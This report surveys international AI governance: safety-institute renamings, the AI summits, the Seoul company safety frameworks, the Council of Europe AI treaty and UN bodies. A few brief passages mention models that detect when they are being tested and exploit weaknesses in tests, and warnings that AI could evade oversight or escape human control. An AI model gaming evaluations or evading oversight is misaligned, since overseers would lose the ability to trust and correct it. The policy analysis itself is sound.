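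The institute's work did therefore change, though its core stayed the same. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, points out that the institute had previously invited grant applications on manipulation of public opinion and on bias in services such as transport. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Kyle said in a letter to a parliamentary committee that other parts of the technology ministry were dealing with bias and discrimination.

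Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control, but this was probably a misreading. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote in the same letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, whether or not their weights were public.

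Kyle announced no change to the institute's budget or access to models. He did not mention the previous autumn's plan to give it a legal basis, which Ilott and Leung had called critical to its power and independence. On the same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. The ministry responsible for testing Anthropic's models was now also seeking a partnership with the company, which gave critics of the institutes' closeness to industry another reason to worry.

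The institute kept growing after its name changed. By spring 2026 it had tested more than 30 models and employed over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of DSIT, its parent ministry.

### The American institute becomes a centre for innovation

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that governments had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

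CAISI stayed within NIST and kept the task of testing models under voluntary agreements with companies. It was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave it tasks more related to competition between countries. It would assess the AI of America's adversaries for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

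Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from reducing long-term risk and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. But MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a piece for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the institute's core mission had continued under a new name, with support from both parties and from industry.

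The later record supports MacKenzie on testing and Carvao on international cooperation. CAISI has tested many models since then, but an institute with a mandate to oppose foreign regulation is an awkward partner for a regulator like the EU's AI Office. The renaming alone can't explain why the United States stopped taking part in the joint tests, because it had already missed the second one in February 2025, a month after Trump took office. Lutnick's statement did not give a budget.

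### The Network drops "safety" too

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). Britain became its coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same.

The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The name may also have helped keep the United States in the group, since the Trump administration had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name, but the UK government did not give this as a reason.

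Of the three renamings, this one seems to have changed the work least. The joint tests had been about measurement from the start, so the new name describes them fairly well. But members described their purpose differently. In 2024 they had promised to help governments understand the risks of AI and to suggest ways of reducing harm. In December 2025 they emphasised measuring what AI can do and increasing public trust so that more people would use it. The announcement did not mention synthetic content or risk assessment, two of the three main topics in San Francisco. It included no new money, and members continued to get access to models through their own arrangements with developers.

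The change in leadership may matter more. Britain has a large technical institute and already led part of the third exercise, so it could plausibly keep the Network active. But the Network relies on one member to coordinate it rather than on a permanent secretariat, so the other members would have to find a replacement if a future British government lost interest.

### Testing leading models in 2026

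The Network still had its ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference. It planned to work next on methods for testing agents. The more consequential tests of new models took place outside the Network.

In August 2024 the American institute signed its first agreements for access to models before release, with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force in a revised form (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

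Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the model could do for someone who got around its protections. Officials from defence, intelligence and other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities. Few outside testers could match this arrangement, which gives much closer access than the British taskforce had in 2023.

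Britain also has access agreements with the major developers. CAISI counts evaluations and may test the same model more than once, so its figure is not directly comparable with Britain's total of more than 30 models. Britain's total also includes models that were already public. TIME reported that in its first year the British institute tested at least three leading models before their release, including Google's Gemini Ultra, in which it found no significant new risks.

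The institutes have gained more access to models despite their name changes, which is the best evidence that their work is substantive. But the American agreements are still voluntary, and neither NIST nor DSIT identifies a model that a company delayed or withheld because of a test. A Network member without such agreements has to rely on published models or on whatever Britain and the United States share, which the mission statement leaves to their judgment.

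## What became of the summits and the promises made at them?

The AI summits have continued and drawn in many more countries, but governments have said less about severe risks since the second one. Companies made the firmest promise of the series at Seoul in 2024, when they pledged not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set for themselves. Twelve of the 20 companies that eventually signed had published the promised safety plans by late 2025, but several of the largest have since weakened that pledge.

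### Four summits

| Summit | Who came | Who endorsed the main statement | Severe risks in the statement | Company pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Just over 100 people | 28 countries and the EU, with the United States and China | A warning of possible catastrophic harm | Access for government testers before release |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Mostly ministers, many of them online | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, then ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | A plan to agree on shared limits | Safety frameworks, and no model above a company's own limits |
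| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Thousands, counting side events | 58 countries, with China but without the United States or Britain | Nothing concrete | Deadline for the Seoul frameworks |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Delegates from over 100 countries | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, with the United States, Britain and China | No mention | Data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages |

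In Seoul, governments tried to make the Bletchley warning more specific. The leaders' text, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), was fairly general. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, reports that they wanted to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. A model might cross one if, for example, it could help someone acquire a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. The ministers aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

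China attended but signed neither statement. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* suggests that Beijing may have been reluctant to join arrangements it saw as centred on the West, though it says the reason is unclear.

The Paris summit opened three weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model that intensified talk of an AI race. France had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains that "action" mainly meant the adoption of AI. The summit did not produce the shared thresholds. The computer scientist Ali Knott found nothing concrete about risk in the final statement, and no mention of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley (Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*). According to the consultancy DGA Group's *Paris AI Action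 Summit* (2025), the organisers removed panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute and moved a discussion of the scientific report to a side event.

The United States and Britain both declined to sign, for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain's renaming of its AI institute three days later fits that explanation. Washington gave no detailed reason, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "handwringing about safety", as DGA Group reports, and he attacked heavy regulation.

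A year later in New Delhi both countries signed, along with China and Russia. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) shows why this was easy. The governments described one initiative after another as "voluntary", a word that occurs ten times in a short text. The words "risk" and "safety" do not occur at all. The nearest passage recognises "the importance of security in AI systems" and recommends voluntary measures led by industry. (Counts of the endorsers vary. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the total at the close, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. Both include international organisations.)

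Despite signing, the United States still explicitly rejected global governance of AI, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the delegation, warned against bureaucracy and centralised control. He offered other countries "AI sovereignty" through American chips, models and data centres that they would control locally. António Guterres replied that policy "cannot be built on guesswork" and that countries need shared facts, according to Common Dreams, an American news site.

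China still spoke in favour of global governance, but it sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris and announced less. The summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday, so this may be weak evidence of how interested China was.

The executives in New Delhi spoke with more urgency than the declaration conveyed. Sam Altman suggested that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away and called again for an international body like the IAEA. Demis Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years.

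### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The full text is available in a database of AI policy documents, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would handle severe risks. The framework had to do several things in order:

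1. Set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them.
2. Explain which safeguards would keep the risks below those thresholds, and how the company would choose them.
3. Describe what the company would do if a model reached a threshold anyway.

In Seoul, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard was good enough. This went beyond anything in the Hiroshima code. Brookings researchers found the Seoul commitments vaguer than the code on matters such as labelling AI-generated content, but noted that Seoul was the only place where companies had agreed to define intolerable risk.

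The promise also left the companies a lot of control. Each chose its own thresholds and judged whether a model had reached them. They were to take advice from their home governments only "as appropriate". They could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly. No government could penalise a company that ignored the promise.

Some developers had frameworks before the Seoul summit. METR's *Published company policies*, a list kept by an American nonprofit that tests AI models, dates the first version of Anthropic's policy to September 2023. The summit spread the practice to companies that had not yet adopted it and gave them a deadline.

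Experience with the earlier Bletchley pledge gave some reason for doubt. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet given the British institute access. Access improved later under the separate agreements between companies and governments.

### Who published a framework

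The deadline was the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, checked the original 16 companies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. In its own announcement, The Midas Project (2025) named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fully kept the promise.

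By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten were among the original 16, the same number that had fully or partly complied at the deadline. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later. The deadline seems to have worked on companies that were willing to act, while the rest seem to have felt little pressure once it had passed.

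IBM summarised its existing rules without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one only for AI that runs on its devices. Six others had published nothing that METR counted: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI, 01.AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They include all three Chinese signatories, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem was not specific to China. More than two years after Seoul, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

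### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework without promising much in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that fully met every criterion would score 100%. The median was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

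The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of risk management, and they chose a demanding standard. Industries like aviation have had decades to develop their practices. It may be fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already do. A company that copied the best existing practice for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The companies fell furthest short on the most ambitious parts of the Seoul text. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Many wrote that they "may consider" a pause, and often left unclear who would decide. Seven scored zero on internal audit, meaning checks by staff independent of those building the model.

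A company's own thresholds may do little to restrain it. Musk's company xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model, which exceeded those thresholds on cyberattack tests, and in August it published a final framework that left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without sharing the evaluation results it had promised.

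These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company may be more careful than its written policies suggest, or may ignore good ones. An outside audit could show whether the companies follow their policies, but few had committed to one.

### The pledge to stop

The most serious change came in 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its policy in February, and METR lists four versions since. The institute campaigned for a pause in 2023 and is not neutral on this question, but a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies, and none received better than a C+ overall.

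Some companies now make their pledges depend on what competitors do, reasoning that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option to slow or pause development, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. But they would want several leading companies, in China as well as the United States, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Governments would probably need to negotiate such an arrangement, but by New Delhi they were no longer using the summits to discuss anything like it.

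The conditional pledges are hard to reconcile with what the companies signed in Seoul, where they did not make stopping depend on anyone else. The companies can argue that they reserved the right to change their approach, but that clause seems to let a company change only how it keeps its promise.

The frameworks have still had some effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. The Seoul text called for this sort of decision, although nobody has shown that the companies would have acted differently without it. Lawmakers have also built on the frameworks. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most powerful models must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California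 requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a breach.

Governments have other ways to stop a model. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The department used export-control rules, which did not come from the summits.

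The pledges companies made in New Delhi were much milder. Developers agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve tests in different languages and cultural settings. Both would be useful, especially in countries where English-language tests work poorly. But a company could keep both pledges and still release a model it knew to be dangerous.

### The scientific report

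The summits' most lasting product is the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim edition came out in time for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

Yoshua Bengio still chairs the International AI Safety Report. He led more than 30 writers for the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. An advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN commented on drafts, as did academics, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided what to change. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. Bengio's team can therefore work faster and write more frankly, but no government has committed itself to the findings.

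Britain seems to pay much of the cost. Its AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 people in the report's 2026 secretariat, the British Crown owns the text, and enquiries go to the British technology ministry. The other five people came from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. This arrangement has given the report the continuity that the summits lack, but makes it dependent on one government and one well-known scientist.

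To avoid overlap with a new UN scientific panel, the report's second edition covered only risks from the most capable models and left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the first edition had covered in 2025. The report therefore kept to the concerns of the Bletchley summit, while later summits moved away from them.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act only after the harm has happened. This is close to the question of whether institutions must wait for a disaster. They also report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit weaknesses in the tests, so the testing institutes may miss a dangerous ability before release.

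The United States backed the report's 2025 edition but declined to back the next one. It is not listed among the countries that nominated advisers in 2026, though China is. American scientists and companies still took part, so the report lost little expertise, but it lost the support of the government with the most influence over leading developers.

There is not much evidence that governments use the report to make decisions. At Seoul they resolved to support future editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. In his, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that safety and security "remain critical priorities" and that the world's methods of managing AI risk were still immature. Later that month his government hosted the summit whose declaration mentioned neither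 the report nor safety. Officials may learn from the report, as its writers intend, but nobody has traced a particular law or decision to it.

### Wider or weaker?

People who followed the summits disagree about whether they lost their purpose or became more representative. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, complains that boosterism replaced serious attention to the gravity of artificial general intelligence. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford wrote that France wanted to race but "isn't looking at the road ahead". IAPS's comparison of the company pledges made in Seoul and New Delhi supports this view.

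Others welcomed the broader agenda. In Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, a member of the French summit's steering committee describes regular consultations on five themes, including work and the public interest, and a week of events involving thousands of people. *The Week* presents India's summit as a move towards AI's practical uses in development, and critics of Bletchley had asked for a similar focus. Twelve African countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, compared with three at Bletchley.

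More governments took part, but it is doubtful that people outside government and industry gained influence. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* reports that the organisers in New Delhi did not let civil society groups attend on the day the Indian prime minister spoke. It mainly criticises the host for giving these groups a place without letting them negotiate what it would be. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* asks future hosts to involve civil society in planning the agenda and to stop giving it "last-day slots in off-center rooms".

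Severe risks probably disappeared from the declarations because of the hosts' aims and the change of government in Washington. Wider membership also does not explain the change, since Kenya, Indonesia, Brazil and India had all signed the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley. France and India both used their summits to attract investment, which gave them little reason to dwell on catastrophe. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put India's gain at $200 billion, and IAPS counted more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure. The United States would not have signed a text that committed it to global rules.

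The declarations became weaker, but some of the safety work had moved elsewhere by then. The testing institutes, the scientific report and the company frameworks all began at the first two summits or grew because of them, and they can continue without a new declaration from each summit. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?*, published around the time of the New Delhi summit, says the event is too crowded and has too many agendas to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It recommends developing proposals in smaller groups and using the large summits to spread them.

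### A series without an office

The summits have no founding treaty, membership rules or budget of their own. Each host pays for its event, invites the guests and chooses the subject. In 2025 the ITU saw the summits changing from ad hoc gatherings into a more structured process. But *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the series still depended on informal arrangements, agendas set by the hosts and an ad hoc secretariat.

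The final statement at Paris did little to guarantee another summit, as Knott noted, but by the end of the New Delhi meeting the next two had hosts. Switzerland will hold one in Geneva in June 2027, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair, and the Emirates will hold another in 2028, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026).

However, the intervals between summits are growing, from six months between Bletchley and Seoul to a planned 16 between New Delhi and Geneva. In the meantime, AI models have become much more capable. In the first half of 2026, when the next summit was still a year away, an Anthropic model called Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system, according to the Future of Life Institute.

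The preparations for Geneva also show how much depends on the host. In February 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said the summit would focus on international law and building common rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Six months later the government set broader priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its trustworthy and safe use. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' announcement, *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), does not mention international law, but safety is at least back among the official aims. The government has also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN for ten years, to shape the summit, which should cost about six million francs, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

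Velasco and colleagues want to make the series less dependent on such choices. They repeat several proposals from a memo they published before the Paris summit (Velasco and Trager (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*):

- Two tracks, so that a large public event does not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.
- A durable secretariat, which could keep records and follow up promises from one host to the next.
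- Coordination between hosts on the agenda.
- Technical meetings in addition to the summits.

A secretariat would probably help most by checking whether companies keep their commitments. The summits had no office with that job, so when the deadline for the Seoul commitments passed, a small nonprofit had to work out which companies had complied. An official body could have asked the companies that published nothing to explain themselves at the next summit, even without power to punish them.

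Bengio and several others who work on the safety report helped write the proposals, so they know the problem well but also have a stake in the answer. The two-track idea would be harder to set up than the secretariat. Someone would have to decide which countries belonged in the smaller group, and those left out could fairly repeat the complaints about Bletchley. The group would need both the United States and China, but Washington rejects global governance and China has stayed out of the Network.

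Governments also have other places to discuss AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) describes two meetings held in summer 2026, the G7 at Évian in France and the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Swiss plan includes consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society in the months before the summit, but the August announcement did not mention a permanent secretariat.

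## Did any treaty or worldwide body follow?

The G7, the summits and the Network produce only voluntary promises. Some governments have since tried to add legal force and worldwide membership, but none of the resulting treaties or bodies has power over a company that builds AI. The Council of Europe has a binding treaty on AI, but too few states have ratified it for it to come into force. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum open to all 193 member states, but neither can make rules. China has persuaded 29 countries to sign an agreement on a new AI organisation.

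### A treaty begun before ChatGPT

A Council of Europe committee finished a paper on what an AI treaty could contain in December 2021, and ministers then told a second committee to write one. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Mexico, joined the negotiations, but China did not. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty (2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

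The new interest in generative AI affected some of the treaty's wording. Negotiators took account of the Hiroshima principles and code, and drew on the Bletchley Declaration. They copied their definition of AI from the OECD's November 2023 revision, which added "content" to the predictions, recommendations and decisions that the 2019 version had listed as outputs of an AI system. The treaty also asks governments to have suitable requirements for identifying AI-generated content.

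The treaty's subject stayed the same, however. The preamble expresses concern about discrimination, unlawful surveillance, censorship and threats to human dignity, but contains no warning about catastrophic harm like the one in the Bletchley Declaration. The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft still had rival wordings in brackets for a passage on privacy and personal data, issues Europeans had argued about long before chatbots.

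### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must try to prevent people from using AI to undermine elections, courts or the separation of powers. They must also require adequate transparency and oversight, and make sure someone is accountable when AI harms people's rights.

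These duties are less demanding than they appear, because the word "maintain" lets a government comply by keeping laws it already has. The explanatory report confirms this and adds that administrative guidance without legal force can also count as a measure. The drafters did not intend to create any new human rights.

The treaty is strictest about public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts", but it can do so either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking other appropriate measures (European Commission, 2025). Norway has chosen to apply the obligations, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will rely on the AI Act, so the treaty adds little to what a company operating there must already do.

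There are also three exemptions:

- **National security.** A government need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Defence.** National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- **Research.** The treaty does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

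The research exemption matters most for frontier AI. The treaty would probably not cover a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in its laboratory, yet the British and American institutes most want to examine models before release.

Lawyers have criticised the treaty's scope. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on an international law blog, warns that unclear scope makes the law less predictable, which is more serious because private companies do so much of the development. It calls the national security provision a "blanket exemption", which slightly overstates it given the conditions attached. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the setting of the negotiations shaped how the treaty covers public authorities and companies. Leaving governments some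 choice in this probably made it easier for countries with very different laws, including the United States, to sign.

### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

A government that signs a treaty shows that it intends to join, but it normally takes on the full duties only after ratification, which often requires a vote in parliament. Ten parties, including Britain, the United States and the EU, signed the AI convention when it opened on 5 September 2024. Albania became the 21st to sign in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

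In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl listed the same 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, and the others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed separately. Six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the convention, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed it.

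Only the EU has ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, completing the process on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. The treaty then comes into force after a waiting period of at least three months, so even if four governments ratified in December 2026, it could not do so before April 2027.

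The United States signed the treaty under Joe Biden. Ratification under Donald Trump looks very unlikely, since his administration said in New Delhi that it rejects global governance of AI.

### The UN's scientific panel

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI. A few days later, at Bletchley, he called for a "sustained and structured conversation" about AI and said oversight should be based on the principles of the UN Charter, according to Northeast Herald's *At UK's AI Summit, Antonio Guterres says risks outweigh rewards* (2023). In September 2024 the advisory body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

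Governments included both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted the same month. In a speech at the UN a year later, Guterres called the compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance". It is universal because every UN member could take part, but it isn't a treaty. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution establishing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

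Guterres announced in New Delhi that the panel's 40 members had been appointed, as UN India reports. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026) dates the speech to 19 February. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

The panel, which the General Assembly had established, finished a preliminary report in time for the Dialogue's first meeting that July. *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), published by the UN information office UNRIC, quotes the panel's warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either by itself or through human misuse. At Bletchley, 28 governments had endorsed the same concern.

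According to Brookings, the panel also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. It also documented links between serious mental health harms and chatbots that flatter or agree with users too readily.

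The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but also to ignore. Bengio's role in both reports may help keep the science consistent, but it also means governments hear from the same scientist twice.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN had invited every member state, and 170 countries took part, according to *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, wrote the article with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister. They co-led the Dialogue's part on safety.

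Wider membership brought different priorities. Before the meeting, organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many poorer countries are more immediately worried that they have no computing power, trained staff or influence over the technology. A worldwide body that follows its members' wishes may therefore spend less of its time on severe risks than the much smaller group at Bletchley did.

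The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

*Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that China sent a massive delegation of officials and executives to the Geneva meetings that week, while almost no senior Trump administration officials and none of the heads of the leading American AI developers attended. In a side room, Chinese speakers told ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere how freely available Chinese models could help their economies.

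In a later Brookings discussion, some participants thought Geneva had given developing countries their first real opportunity to shape global AI governance, while others found the talks there abstract and saw no clear way forward.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want models to pass independent tests against agreed thresholds before release. They point out that the panel has no formal way to bring its evidence into the Dialogue's negotiations. They propose a common safety baseline that would draw on the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and earlier OECD and UNESCO texts. If the UN adopted it, the promises of 2023 and 2024 would remain voluntary but would extend to many countries that had no part in writing them.

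Unlike the summits, the Dialogue has a secretariat, which the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital envoy share. Its future is less secure than the panel's, because the General Assembly gave the panel three years but has authorised only one more meeting of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and called a high-level meeting on AI and international security for the 23rd. Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, briefed the members. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control.

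*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the positions of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto the Council's resolutions.

| Government | Position at the meeting |
|---|---|
| France | AI should not develop faster than people can understand and control its risks. Countries should write rules together within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism. |
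| Britain | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and prepare better for accidents. The full benefits depend on regulation. |
| China | Countries should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security. |
| United States | Rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause. |
| Russia | Humans must keep control of AI, but each state should decide on the controls. International talks should be between governments and work by consensus. |

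The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes the main division as between the United States, which rejected international controls, and China, which called for shared governance. China's position was easier to take, since a general call for cooperation does not commit it to letting anyone inspect Chinese models. Russia's insistence on national control was closer to the American view than to the French one.

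The American executives asked for more than their own government would accept. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted fast reporting of incidents and common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to check one another's claims. Bengio wanted a shared definition of an AI incident and a common system for reporting them.

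France raised loss of control over AI at the UN Security Council, the one UN body that can impose binding measures on states. Xinhua reports speeches but no resolution, and the members were far from agreeing on binding measures.

### A framework within a year

Two months later, on 23 November, Guterres made a more specific request at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested starting with an agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management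 framework within a year* (2026).

Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants in the Bridgetown summit wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, although control and wider access do not always go together. The summit's formal call to action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

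Guterres repeated his request to the Security Council the next day and added that the companies must be accountable. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments "acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His proposal goes well beyond the panel and the Dialogue by including common minimum requirements for frontier systems and independent oversight.

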